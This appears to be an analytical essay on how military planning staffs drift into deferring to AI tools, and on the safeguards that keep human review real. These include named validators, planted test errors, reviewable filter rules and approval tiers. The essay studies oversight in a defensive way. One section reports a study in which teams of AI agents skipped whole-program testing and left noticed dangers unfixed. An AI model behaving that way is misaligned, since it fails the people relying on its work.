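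Later the brigade connects the estimate to the tool that proposes courses of action, and the tool drops every option the estimate marks as unsupportable. The commander sees three ways to attack the bridge head-on and picks one. The division's staff might notice the missing ford when they review the plan, but that is less likely if they use the same model. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) call this loss of variety "algorithmic monoculture" and argue that it makes surprise and deception harder to recognise.

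A year later, the officers who could build a fuel estimate by hand have moved to other posts. Their successors can compare totals, but they have never had to judge how much more fuel trucks burn on steep, muddy tracks. A manpower review finds that the section has too little to do, and the brigade loses two logistics planners. A full check is now impossible even when the officer wants one. Somebody then notices that the required checks are not being done and amends the procedure to require review "by exception". This amendment is the last of the changes that reduced human control of the estimate, and the only one made through an official decision.

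The stages can come in a different order. A budget cut might remove the planners first and force the remaining staff to check less. The evidence for light checking and anchoring is much stronger than the evidence for fading skills, and the final stages are so far mostly a reasonable prediction.

### Drift and deliberate delegation

The brigade could have arrived at the same lighter checks through a good decision. The commander might have had the section compare six weeks of AI estimates, including those nobody had questioned, with the fuel the battalions burned. If the errors had been few and small, the commander could have ordered the officer to check only at each change of shift and whenever the margin fell below a set limit.

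An order granting the AI authority would record who granted it, for which task, on what evidence and with how much tolerance for error. If the vendor later replaced the model, the staff would know which decision to reopen. Staff who relied on the old model out of habit would have no such record, and would carry the habit over to the new model.

When a staff rewrites its procedure after practice has drifted for years, the change is a deliberate decision to give AI more authority only if someone gathered evidence that could have counted against it. A date and a signature on the new procedure don't show that anyone did. A year of use without trouble is poor evidence, because a staff that has stopped checking the AI's outputs will find little trouble even if the outputs are wrong.

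Drift does not always make the results worse, since software may well estimate fuel better than a tired captain. But if nobody has measured the software's errors or accepted the risk, the brigade is relying on luck, and the officer whose name is on the estimate is accountable for work they no longer control.

### Why better software can let more errors through

A more accurate tool can increase the number of errors that reach the commander if people check it less. The share of outputs that are wrong and unnoticed equals the error rate multiplied by the share of errors that reviewers miss. The figures below are invented and assume that an officer reviews 1,000 hourly fuel estimates, about six weeks' worth.

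| | Early software | Improved software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong estimates | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| Share of errors caught | 90% | 30% |
| Errors caught | 90 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 10 (1.0%) | 14 (1.4%) |

The improved software makes a fifth as many errors, but four more get through than before because the officer catches a smaller share of them. If the officer had kept catching 90%, only two errors would have got through. The brigade is better off with the new software as long as the officer catches more than half of its errors.

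The example also suggests why checking might slacken. The officer finds about two mistakes a day with the early software, so the work feels worthwhile, but only one a week with the improved version. A headquarters that counts only the errors it catches would see the error rate fall from 9% to 0.6% and think the software had improved fifteenfold, when the real improvement is fivefold. Its records would support even lighter checks just as more errors were getting through.

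There is evidence that the catch rate would fall, but how far it would fall in practice is unknown. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors because those that remain are harder to see, like the choice of an infrared weapon for a cloudy day in the Air Force's DASH experiments.

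An error count doesn't measure how much each error matters. Fourteen small errors in a fuel estimate may do less harm than ten large ones, and the officer may use the time saved to find a more serious mistake elsewhere in the plan. A commander could reasonably accept that trade-off, but only if somebody knew about the fourteen errors.

### The War College game

The most quoted example of deference in a planning team comes from the US Army War College. On 18 July 2025, officers on a course for theatre army staffs, which run Army operations across a region, played a war game set in the Pacific. One team had Donovan, the planning tool from the college's other exercises, running on GPT-4o. Wilcox and Metcalf report that the organisers discouraged the team from using it at first because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The team asked it for a plan as soon as the rules allowed.

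The plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players realised this about thirty minutes into the game, but one of them still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the flawed plan anchored the team, stifled the players' own ideas, delayed necessary changes and nearly made them lose the game.

The player made the remark after the team had found the flaw, defending the plan against evidence that everyone at the table could see. This is a clear example of automation bias, but it was one remark by one player, and the team eventually corrected its plan. No other team played the same game with a flawed plan from a human for comparison. A staff can also stick with a confident colonel's first idea for half an hour, and few captains would find it easier to contradict the colonel than the AI. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence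 "anecdotal and experiential" and say it indicates what is likely without user training and better models.

The game also does not fit well with the usual account of drift, in which people come to trust software because it has performed well. This team deferred to the software from the start, even though it had not seen a long run of good plans and had received a warning.

### What makes people defer

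Controlled experiments show more clearly when people follow bad advice, although few involve planning. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on how people monitor automated systems. They found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not cure it. Automation bias also affected experts and teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. The review predates language models, but a planning staff working overnight has the same divided attention.

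The largest military experiment, Horowitz and Kahn's (2023) *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft in pictures as friendly or hostile. Each aircraft was partly hidden, and participants had seven or ten seconds to look at it. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was right or wrong at random. They could keep or change their answer.

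People with the least background in AI had about a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. If they are right, a short course in AI might make an officer trust it more than no course would. However, the experiment compared different people, so it does not show how training changes one person. Changing an answer was also sometimes correct.

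Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier trials, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials and the civilians in 9.0%, but these percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When only trials with wrong advice were counted, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task.

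The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an adviser described as extensively tested as for one still in testing, while the civilians hardly distinguished between them. This is encouraging and conflicts with the older finding that training does not help. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it, because the cadets knew more about AI to begin with and the two surveys took place three years apart.

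These rates are far below the 60 to 80% that Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite for how often people in high-stakes settings accept automated recommendations even when they are demonstrably wrong. Acceptance probably depends so much on the task that no single figure is useful. A cadet can check a wing against a diagram in a few seconds, but an officer has no similar reference for checking a prediction of the enemy's next move.

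### Advice without feedback

How hard advice is to check matters even more when people don't find out afterwards whether it was right. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered thirty questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The chatbot always argued for the correct answer with some participants and for the wrong one with others.

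Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation came to rely on the helpful chatbot 67% of the time and on the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Participants who received no feedback did not learn which chatbot to believe. The one that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right persuaded them 38% of the time.

Trust in the chatbots also tended to be high from the first conversations, and it fell only when participants saw evidence of mistakes. In a further experiment, people followed chatbots 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. These results fit the War College game better than the idea that trust is earned over months. Drift may often begin with trust that people already have when they start using AI and that nothing in their work corrects.

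The questions were deliberately hard, so participants could not rely much on their own knowledge. Students in a preliminary test got only 47% right when choosing between two answers. Participants also had just five conversations, while an officer might use the same tool for a year. Even so, the experiments suggest that officers are most likely to misjudge how far to trust the software in planning tasks where they don't find out whether it was right. A logistics officer finds out within days how much fuel the battalions burned, and could adjust their trust accordingly. An intelligence officer may never learn whether a prediction was sound, because the enemy may have changed its plan, or the brigade may have acted on the prediction and altered the outcome.

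### When the sources seem to agree

Citations are commonly used to let readers check an AI's claims, but they can also make a wrong claim more convincing. In Chanda, Wies and colleagues' (2026) *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 doctors answered questions about skin disease, then saw an AI answer with its sources and could revise their own. The doctors also judged whether each source supported the AI's answer.

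With the tool, the doctors' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. When the doctors had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

Those numbers are small, and the doctors rated the sources themselves. Some may have rated a source generously because they already found the wrong answer persuasive. The pattern is still a concern for staffs that plan to check AI estimates by following the citations. An intelligence summary might cite a real report of vehicles north of the bridge and wrongly conclude that the enemy's reserve is there. An officer who opens the report will see that it does mention the vehicles and may feel that the check is complete.

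How people work with a draft also seems to affect whether they accept its errors. For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded mouse and keyboard activity while people used a language model that sometimes gave plausible misinformation. Those who avoided the misinformation tended to read the task carefully first and to work more independently once they had verified an answer, while those who accepted it kept returning to the model's responses. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), which summarises the study of 77 people, reports that those who accepted the misinformation also copied whole paragraphs and sometimes accepted false statements despite hesitating.

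The study shows a correlation, which may exist simply because careful people read tasks more carefully. If so, making a careless officer read the division's order first might change little. But it is worrying when staff officers hesitate over AI text and then accept it, because the plan doesn't record their doubt and the commander sees only a confident paragraph.

### What officers say about trust

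Senior officers do not say they would let software take over. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The officers read descriptions of AI systems used in a large war, with nine features varied at random, and rated their trust in each system. Lushenko explains in Brookings' *Trust but verify* that earlier research on soldiers in Australia and Korea mainly described their attitudes and could not show which features of a system changed their trust.

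On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), the officers rated systems that shared control with people 0.68 on average and fully autonomous ones 0.59. The most precise systems scored 0.70 and the least precise 0.59. International regulation also raised trust, and large numbers of civilian deaths lowered it most. One officer wrote that they would never fully trust AI, no matter how good it was.

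These preferences are sensible and count against the idea that the military trusts machines blindly, although even full autonomy scored above the midpoint of the scale. But the officers' wish for human control is weak evidence of how they would check the fortieth estimate of a night shift, because Lushenko measured attitudes towards described systems, and drift takes place in behaviour towards familiar ones. Someone can sincerely want human oversight and still approve a document without reading it.

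Officers also take cues from one another. Lushenko notes that people may trust AI after watching others use it, and that leaders set the norms their subordinates follow. If the brigade commander praises the staff for producing an estimate in five minutes, a captain who spends an hour checking it may look slow.

### Fading skills and missing people

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat argue that deference to AI becomes a habit and weakens command judgement over time. They draw on the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, who thought that experience and repeated practice improved a commander's ability to grasp a confused situation quickly. If software does the work that provides this practice, officers may never develop that ability. The argument is plausible, but it rests on theory, and no controlled study appears to have followed military planners long enough to test it.

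Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the tool and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so changes in workload or in the patients may explain part of the fall. Spotting a growth on a screen is also quite different from judging whether a brigade can supply a river crossing. But if experienced specialists can lose some of a skill within months, a military staff has reason to test its officers without AI periodically.

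A planner can recover lost skill with practice, but a headquarters that has cut the planner's post may need years to train a replacement. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with only twenty people, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. An army would be foolish to ignore such a large reduction in staff, but twenty people can examine only a small part of what the software produces.

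CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns of an organisational bias in which leaders who overrate a decision-support system may rush decisions or assign too few people to them. Staff cuts are usually deliberate, budgeted and formally approved, but authority shifts to the system unintentionally when the people who approve them count the hours saved and overlook the checks done in some of those hours. The remaining officers may still have formal authority over every estimate but little practical chance to use it.

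### Good advice that people reject

People also reject correct AI advice. Kahn and colleagues call this "algorithm aversion" and report it in 44.4% of trials for the cadets and 45.1% for the civilians, far above the rates for following wrong advice. Those figures are probably too high. The number of trials is about equal to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the count seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

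The skin-disease experiment gives a cleaner measure. When the doctors were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer in 64.3% of cases and kept their own wrong answer in the other 35.7%. Too little trust in AI can therefore cause substantial losses, as well as too much.

Rejecting a system's correct output can be deadly. In 1988 the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead.

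A staff can swing from trusting AI too much to trusting it too little. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people distrust a system more after seeing it fail, even if it is usually very reliable. After one embarrassing error in the fuel estimate, the brigade might stop using the tool and go back to slower estimates with more mistakes. Drift is therefore a risk but not inevitable, and some headquarters will use AI too little for years. Telling officers to be more sceptical would help those who accept everything but harm those who already reject good advice.

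### What targeting cases can show

Most of the operational evidence comes from choosing and attacking targets. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a complicated series of human and machine failures. It began with an error in an automated aid, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made it worse.

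Planners can learn the most from how units train their crews. A crew with seconds to react will mostly do what its unit taught it, so blaming the last person at the console explains little. A planning headquarters also sets defaults, for instance by letting an estimate pass into other tools unless somebody stops it.

The evidence from Gaza is more disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing anonymous intelligence officers, reported that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking each suspected militant marked by a system called Lavender, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues think the 20-second figure was probably wrong, based on later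 reporting by The Washington Post. In their view, the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

Both accounts of Lavender suggest that people deliberately gave the system authority, although it is often cited as a case of humans gradually deferring to AI. If Kahn and colleagues are right, commanders set the threshold. The magazine reported that the army approved wide use of the system after checking a sample and finding it about 90% accurate. Deliberate delegation can lead to more deaths than gradual deference, and this decision would have been a terrible one if a 20-second review was the only safeguard against air strikes on the other 10%.

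In the 2026 campaign against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. According to Kahn and colleagues, information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived within minutes, and this was a key part of how American forces attacked thousands of targets in a short time. Such speed is a good reason to ask how carefully anyone checked the information, but speed alone doesn't show whether the checking was careful, because software can also save hours on routine work and leave more time for review.

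A deadly strike on a school in Minab has drawn attention to the use of AI in the campaign. AI's role in the strike, if any, does not appear to be publicly established. Outdated information in a target file, a false identification by software or a hurried human approval could each lead to such a strike, and each would need a different remedy. Only the hurried approval would be evidence of deference to AI. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control as AI shortens the time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Their warning about the process is fair, but it does not establish what happened at Minab.

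Such cases can show planners that a required human approval may provide little protection when time is short and the unit expects agreement. They cannot be used to estimate how often planning staffs miss errors, because the public hears about the cases that ended badly and almost never about those in which an officer caught a mistake. Planning also has no single moment of decision, as targeting does, so a bad AI summary may influence a plan without anyone being able to say when.

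A planning staff usually has hours where a missile crew has seconds, which should make careful review much easier. But a commander can also choose to issue the order sooner or use the time to plan a second operation. If a brigade cuts its planning cycle from 23 hours to six because drafts arrive faster, the time for checking them will also shrink unless someone sets it aside.

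## What can keep the boundaries in place?

A headquarters can protect time for checking only if it decides what to check and who will check it before a deadline arrives. In their Modern War Institute article, the three captains from Fort Polk recommend that brigades write limits on AI into their standing procedures before an operation. They also want one authoritative copy of each product, version control and a named validator for each kind of product. They think a brigade that adopts AI without these controls is worse off than one that does not use AI.

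Putting limits in writing takes perhaps a few days of staff time. A captain can then cite an order when refusing to forward an unchecked estimate, which is easier than arguing with a colonel. No published experiment appears to have compared planning staffs with and without such limits, and staffs can easily stop following a rule that remains on paper. Specific rules are more likely to be followed than a call for "appropriate judgement", because an inspector can check, for example, whether the logistics officer compared the truck counts with the battalions' returns.

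### Naming one person

The best recent evidence for naming one responsible person comes from teams of AI agents. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but no program could do both.

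With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. Agents in teams tended to stay within their assigned part. They tested the complete program less often and were less likely to fix a danger they had noticed. Across the models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap.

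Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every agent that it was responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy was to write a safety specification and name one agent as safety lead, with the power to change any part of the program. Naming a lead without the specification worked well on three models and unevenly on two.

All five models came from one company, and officers may behave differently from agents. But a military staff also divides its work into parts, and a logistics officer could approve a correct fuel annex for a plan that leaves the engineers without fuel. A brigade therefore needs one named officer who checks the whole plan and can hold it back, as well as a validator for each product.

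Adding a second checker helps less than one would expect from simple arithmetic. If two people each find 70% of faults and work independently, together they should find 91%. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) tested this with people searching simulated mammograms for rare targets. Second inspectors spent significantly less time searching when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when they could not. Pairs found more targets than individuals either way, though pairs working blind also raised more false alarms than individuals.

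A brigade could use the blind version by giving the second officer a clean copy of the AI draft. This doubles the work, so it makes sense mainly for products where a mistake could kill people, such as the artillery timetable.

### Making people think before they accept

Some safeguards make people reason for themselves before they can use the software's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an early test in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals, found the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click to request them.

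When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately found the right ingredient 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to pause or act before seeing it and 49% for people without AI. Across all the questions, however, making people pause or act first made no clear difference, with 57% correct against 56%. It presumably also led people to reject some good advice. Participants also found these designs more complex, which matters for a safeguard that tired officers have to use every day.

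Choosing which questions to ask reviewers is also hard. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 214 people reviewed AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. People who answered questions about a plan's assumptions accepted flawed work less often than people who answered "what if" questions about changing a step. But they did not clearly do better than people who were asked no questions, and they were less accurate after adjustment for differences between participants and tasks. Participants rated the "what if" questions as more helpful, so a staff should not choose questions by how helpful reviewers find them.

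The evidence for writing first is better, provided there is enough time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of documents and write a reasoned decision on a civic problem. Some had a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all.

| Chatbot available | Essay score with 10 minutes | Essay score with 30 minutes |
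|---|---|---|
| First third only | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Last third only | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

When people had 30 minutes, those who started without the chatbot tended to write better essays. The differences between individual groups at 30 minutes were not statistically clear, but the overall reversal between the short and long tasks was. Getting the chatbot late also made essays less one-sided than never having it, while people who had it throughout remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. For a brigade with a day to plan, these results support sketching a plan first and consulting AI later.

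Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's can also make people cling to a wrong one. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers differed from the AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident in their own and 36% of the time when they were most confident. The link between confidence and switching remained after adjustment for whether the AI was right. A confident commander could therefore sketch a plan, see good advice against it and keep it anyway. Writing down in advance what evidence would change the plan might help, though nobody seems to have tested that on a planning staff.

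### Asking for reasons

Hospitals have long used software whose advice people must accept or override. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 warnings about possible drug interactions. Many such warnings are inappropriate, so most of these overrides may have been sensible. But frequent false alarms can make overriding a habit and lead doctors to miss a warning that matters, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*.

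Requiring people to give a reason for a decision doesn't necessarily make them think about it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a system that advised doctors on treating high blood pressure and made them pick a reason from a list when they overrode its advice. They picked a reason for 742 of 1,243 alerts, most often "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". An investigator could not tell from that choice whether the doctor had considered the advice. The 98 comments that users typed were more informative, explaining, for example, that a patient could not tolerate the recommended drug.

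A planning staff should ask officers to write a sentence explaining why they accepted or rejected the software's advice, but only for products that feed directly into a commander's decision. The sentence should name evidence, for example that the estimate matches the returns from all three battalions. If officers only have to explain rejections, they can finish a shift more easily by accepting the advice.

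### Testing the reviewers

Reviewers are poor judges of their own reviews. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Some of the faults passed the automatic checks and could be found only by careful reading or a well-chosen test. Participants resolved 10 of 36 such faults (28%) in the first round and, after seeing their results, 18 of 35 (51%) in the second, though practice may explain part of the gain.

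Participants rated their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of the failed cases with a confidence rating. The time they took was a better indicator of success, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the fault and 5.8 minutes where they did not. A visible failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The last figure comes from just six people, but it suggests that one visible failure will not keep a staff alert for the rest of a campaign.

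Planted errors could provide regular reminders. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that many airports project images of fictional weapons onto X-rays of real baggage, which gives screeners feedback and lets managers measure their performance. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on students looking for a letter T that appeared in only 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained a T improved detection of the rare Ts.

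The benefit of planting targets depended on how closely they resembled real ones. If a brigade plants only wrong truck counts, its officers will probably get better at finding those but not at noticing a missing ford. The planted errors should include omissions, old terrain data and sources that don't support the claims they're cited for.

A few planted errors cannot measure a reviewer precisely. An officer who catches 18 of 20 has caught 90%, but the officer's true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 97%. Planting errors also takes work, and one might end up in a real order. Another officer should keep a list of the planted errors and confirm that all of them are gone before release. In combat, it would be safer to plant errors only in copies that nobody will use.

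Logs can show whether officers are still reviewing the software's work between these tests. Annett and Giordano want auditable decision logs, but if a log contains only overrides, a month without any could mean that the software performed well or that the validator accepted everything without checking. The log should also record acceptances, how long each review took, which sources the officer opened and how many planted errors the officer caught. These records are easy to collect, but somebody has to read them, and officers can fake review times by leaving a document open.

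### Why nobody can review everything

These safeguards assume that a person can look at the software's output, and sometimes there is too much of it. In one of the Air Force's DASH experiments, vendors' tools each produced more than 6,000 options in an hour. At one minute each:

6,000 options × 1 minute = 6,000 minutes = 100 hours

A minute is very little time to judge a plan for seizing a bridge. Even at one plan a minute, an officer working through a 23-hour planning cycle without a break could read only 1,380 plans, and keeping pace with the software would take 100 officers.

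A person or a program therefore has to filter the options. If the commander sees three, the filter has removed the other 5,997 and has more practical authority over the plan than most of the staff. This is true whether the filter is a scoring program, a second AI model or a major with a spreadsheet.

Reading a random sample of the rejected options helps a little. Suppose 1% of them use an approach the commander would have wanted to consider. Reading 300 takes five hours and gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of these, while reading 30 takes half an hour and gives a 26% chance.

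Reviewing the filter's rules is usually better. The software could report how many options each rule removed, with a few examples and the data behind them. If one rule removed 2,000 options because the ford was impassable, an officer could check the age of that one piece of terrain data in a couple of minutes. This works only if the filter uses rules that people can read. A model that gives each option an overall score may have no such rules to review, which is a good reason not to use it for the initial filtering. The commander should approve the rules before the software runs, because approving them afterwards encourages everyone to defend the three options already on the screen.

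### Approval checkpoints and built-in preferences

Annett and Giordano think human approval at the end comes too late, since the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets. But requiring approval at every intermediate step would lose the speed that makes AI attractive. Their alternative, Synthesized Command and Control, would build the commander's preferences into the software beforehand as constraints and weights.

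They describe a system's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies, where frequency is how often something changes. The commander's intent and legal limits change slowly, so they have low frequencies, while reactions to new reports change quickly and have high ones. A(*f*) is the system's own activity at each frequency *f*. A weighting function, W(*f*), strengthens or weakens that activity, and applying it to A(*f*) gives S(*f*), the system's behaviour in practice. For the brigade, a ban on shelling the village would stay fixed while the software revised its routes with every new report.

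This approach has an advantage over checkpoints because a constraint applies to all 6,000 options as the software produces them, and it works equally well at any hour, however tired the staff are. But the proposal is a concept, and Annett and Giordano report no trial of it.

Built-in preferences fail when they are incomplete. Suppose the commander asks the software for a plan to seize a bridge with few casualties, but forgets to add that the division's tanks must cross it the next day. The software might recommend a bombardment that wrecks the bridge. An experienced staff officer would probably have known to keep it intact without being told.

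Preferences can also go out of date, as when the division moves its main attack elsewhere and the bridge is no longer worth the same losses. The spectrum model may be particularly prone to this error because it treats intent as slow to change. A sudden change of mission could look like the rapid variation that the system is meant to dampen.

The two methods work better together. In their earlier commentary, Annett and Giordano themselves kept mandatory human checkpoints at set thresholds. A brigade should place its checkpoints where options are eliminated: when the commander approves the filter's rules, when the filter has run, and before the warning order leaves the headquarters. The commander could also test the software's built-in preferences by choosing a plan from each of several pairs and comparing those choices with the software's. The preferences should expire whenever the division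 changes its order, so that the software stops and prompts for new ones.

### Moving a task between tiers

There also needs to be a way to change the limits, because staff will stop respecting a rule that isn't updated as software improves. Suppose the brigade wants to let AI take the lead in concluding, in the logistics estimate, whether the brigade can support the upstream crossing. Until now the logistics officer has written that conclusion with AI support.

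The commander should approve the change in writing, after hearing from the validator and from an officer outside the logistics section. The logistics section's support for the change is weak evidence, because the change would save the section work. A brigade commander cannot relax a limit set by law or by a higher headquarters. Good test scores would not justify moving risk acceptance out of the human-only tier, because they cannot show how many casualties a bridge is worth.

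In the test, the software and the logistics officers would separately judge the same past cases from the same data, and the brigade would compare both sets of judgements with what happened. The test would need many cases, because even if 60 independent cases produce no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases without a serious error. Hourly fuel figures would provide 300 cases in less than two weeks, but neighbouring hours resemble each other, so they count for less than independent cases. There may never be 60 conclusions about river crossings to test, in which case the boundary for that task should not move.

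War games can supply some of the cases and expose faults that a demonstration would hide. Wilcox and Pfaff report that organisers of a week-long classified game in May 2025 discovered that the planning tool Donovan produced movement times without calculating them. The programme that funded the licences could not pay for further development, so the tool did not improve. A commander therefore has to be able to withdraw authority from a tool without waiting for the vendor to repair it.

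The brigade should also test its tools in the combination it will use. In the experiments by Srinivasan and colleagues, the model with the largest gap between team and single-agent results on the sepsis task had the smallest gap on the news recommender task. A good result for one agent on one task was a poor predictor of how a team would do on another. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues, however, that most organisations cannot afford to fully test agents that carry out many steps, and that people must supervise them while they work.

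The approval should name the model version, data sources, type of operation, validator and expiry date. It should also list the events that send the task back.

| Event | Immediate effect | What restores AI-led work |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor replaces the model, or a data source changes | The task returns to AI-supported | The new version passes the same tests |
| The validator catches too few planted errors | A second officer checks the work and the validator retrains | The validator passes a fresh set |
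| A serious error reaches a battalion | The task returns to AI-supported | The commander decides after an investigation |
| The validator and deputy are both absent | The draft goes no further | The commander names a replacement |
| The approval expires | The task returns to AI-supported | The commander reviews new evidence |

Airport security has a precedent for the second event. Becker and colleagues note that American baggage screeners must take remedial training if their monthly performance falls below a set standard.

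Reducing AI's authority over a task should be easier than expanding it. Any validator should be able to reduce it immediately, but only the commander should be able to restore AI-led work. The brigade must define a "serious error" beforehand, or it could lose a useful tool over one embarrassing but harmless mistake.

### When time is short

Strict limits can get people killed if the enemy counterattacks while officers are still completing a checklist. Annett and Giordano would allow AI more autonomy in time-sensitive operations, with safeguards, and require deeper human involvement when the risk is high. Results from Zhi and colleagues give some support to the case for speed. When people had only ten minutes to write an essay, those who had the chatbot from the start wrote the best essays, and those who got it near the end wrote the worst.

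However, that experiment did not test what happens when the AI is wrong, because the researchers found no case of their chatbot misrepresenting the documents. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, found signs that time pressure increased the weight they gave to AI advice. Relaxing the limits under pressure thus removes a check when people already seem less likely to disagree with the software. Many urgent decisions are also risky, so a rule that grants AI more autonomy for urgency and less for risk does not settle how much autonomy to grant when a battalion is under attack.

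And since commanders can set themselves an earlier deadline, an exception for urgency would be available whenever somebody was impatient.

A brigade can deal with most of this by writing emergency rules beforehand. These would specify who may invoke them, which checks the staff may skip and when the normal rules return. The staff might skip the written reasons and the second checker, but still compare the artillery timetable with the troops' movements, because an error there could kill the brigade's own soldiers within the hour. The staff should mark each product issued under the emergency rules to show what nobody checked. Afterwards, another officer should review the products and the decision to invoke the rules.

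### Smaller staffs and planning by hand

Nearly all these safeguards need people, and the smaller headquarters that Richards and Arrington want would have fewer to spare. Such a headquarters may not have a second officer qualified to check the fuel estimate, or anyone with time to plant errors in it.

Suppose an eight-person staff produces 12 AI-led products a day, and checking each one properly takes 40 minutes. Checking them all once takes eight hours, and a blind second check takes another eight, so two of the eight officers would spend their whole working day checking. An army should therefore work out how many hours of checking it needs before it cuts posts. Validators at a higher headquarters could do some of the checking, but only while the network is working.

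Small staffs may have an advantage because responsibility is harder to lose among a few people. The AI teams in the November experiments did worse than single agents largely because so many of them treated the complete program as somebody else's responsibility. A small staff with one clearly responsible officer might check a plan better than a large one in which everyone signs off on a part. The pilot headquarters that Richards and Arrington propose could test this if it measured missed errors as well as speed.

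Planning without its software is the test a small staff is most likely to fail. The captains from Fort Polk advise a brigade to establish which tools still work when the connection fails before it rehearses this. Rehearsals take scarce training time, and no trial shows how often a staff needs them to keep its skills. But they are the most direct way to find out whether officers can still do the work they are supposed to be checking.

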